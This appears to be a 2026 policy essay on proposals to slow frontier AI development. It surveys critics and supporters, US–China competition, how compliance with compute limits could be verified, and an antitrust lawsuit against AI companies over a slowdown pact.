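The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that slowing down a little is absurd. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 km/h, but that the only safe option was to stop the car. After reading the November essay, he changed his estimate of Amodei's target speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Häggström thinks there may be fewer than six generations left before that happens.

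He wants companies to stop and raise awareness of the danger, even if their rivals carry on. In his view, someone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, without conditions.

If Anthropic really is on track to destroy the world, it is hard to disagree that it should stop. But if only one company stops, the direct delay is at most about as long as that company's lead. If Anthropic were two months ahead of its closest rival, stopping would delay frontier AI by about two months, which is roughly what the proposed waiting period gains for the automation of AI research. Stopping would also leave the rival in front. The case for stopping alone therefore depends mostly on whether it would shock governments or other companies into following. A leading AI company giving up a fortune out of fear of its own product would get attention, but nobody knows whether that would be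 enough.

Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects to a pause because AI progress might resume later in worse conditions. He prefers to adjust the speed of AI progress according to how well institutions are coping, but admits nobody yet knows what this would mean in practice.

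Other people's plans centre on an international agreement. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, while the two governments negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insists on racing, he thinks the companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, commented when signing the July statement that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

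Some powerful people oppose any slowdown. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks the US would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and trusts AI companies to regulate themselves. The companies' own employees have warned that competition makes self-regulation very hard.

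A better argument against delay is that it could postpone cures. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, many people could die because of a two-year slowdown. The slowdown would still be worth it if it greatly reduced the chance of a catastrophe, but the possible deaths are a good reason to use the extra time well.

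### Is pacing a Cold War tactic?

Within days of Amodei's September essay, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering" and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry saw the essay as further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while asking Washington to restrict China's access to chips and models. A researcher noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

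These criticisms are partly fair. Amodei does want to preserve the American lead, and his company would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. But the danger he describes could be real even if he has a commercial motive for describing it, and the critics mostly attacked what he said about China and largely ignored the danger.

Chinese opinion is also more varied than the official reaction suggests. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that much of China's technology and policy community is sceptical about pacing but hasn't rejected it. Many doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that the plan is feasible. In conversations, some influential people said they were increasingly concerned about the risks of the most advanced AI and interested in pacing as one response. The July statement, which didn't attack China, had prompted no official Chinese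 response.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten China's AI progress to get a mutual slowdown. Threats might get China to negotiate, but they would also confirm what the Global Times has been telling its readers.

Without a deal, a slowdown could use up the American lead. By Raschka's comparison, the best downloadable Chinese model is about three months behind the best public closed models. A 60-day wait might delay superintelligence by four months, so the lead looks too short, but there are two reasons to think the United States could slow down anyway.

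*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that a slowdown in America would slow China too. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal American research, so they would have less to copy.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company may have about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could then keep level with that counterpart while using less than a third of its computing power. Parrack also thinks pacing may slow progress little overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This is plausible for a small slowdown, but less so for one that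 lasts many years, since China could build or smuggle more chips in that time.

### How would anyone check?

Companies have a similar problem with each other. If they all wait 60 days, none falls behind, but a company that waits alone gives its rivals up to 60 days to catch up. A company that secretly breaks the rule gains the most, so each needs a way to check that the others are following it.

Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry first has to agree on what to measure, such as the models' abilities or the computing power spent on research. They also warn that the science of verification is at an early stage, so it isn't clear what evaluators could prove.

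The AI Futures Project proposes starting with computing power. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each one as capability research or something else, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing rule needs such a system. Even a waiting period fails if the company can use its new model on chips nobody monitors.

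Classifying the jobs will be difficult. An experiment meant to make a model more honest might also make it more useful, and a company under pressure has a strong reason to label it safety research. Larsen and Dean therefore count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This rule closes the loophole, but it could discourage some of the safety research that the extra time is meant for.

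### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged this in September and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start on safety. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably the same day.

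Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements and cites the Sherman Act, America's main law against such agreements. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer thinks AI could kill everyone if private deals between powerful companies decide how safe it has to be.

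Many people distrust the request for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration saw as an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse. Companies may not need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown requires special protection or existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation.

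The critics have good reason to be wary, because four companies that agree to train fewer models could also save billions of dollars and charge customers more. But if the law stops companies from discussing a slowdown, each has to slow down alone or not at all. A lawsuit like this one may discourage them from talking even if it fails.

Legislation would avoid most of this problem. If Congress required every company to wait 60 days, the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. The plaintiffs also say they don't object to companies asking the government for rules. But Leicht and Singer think Congress is unlikely to act in time.
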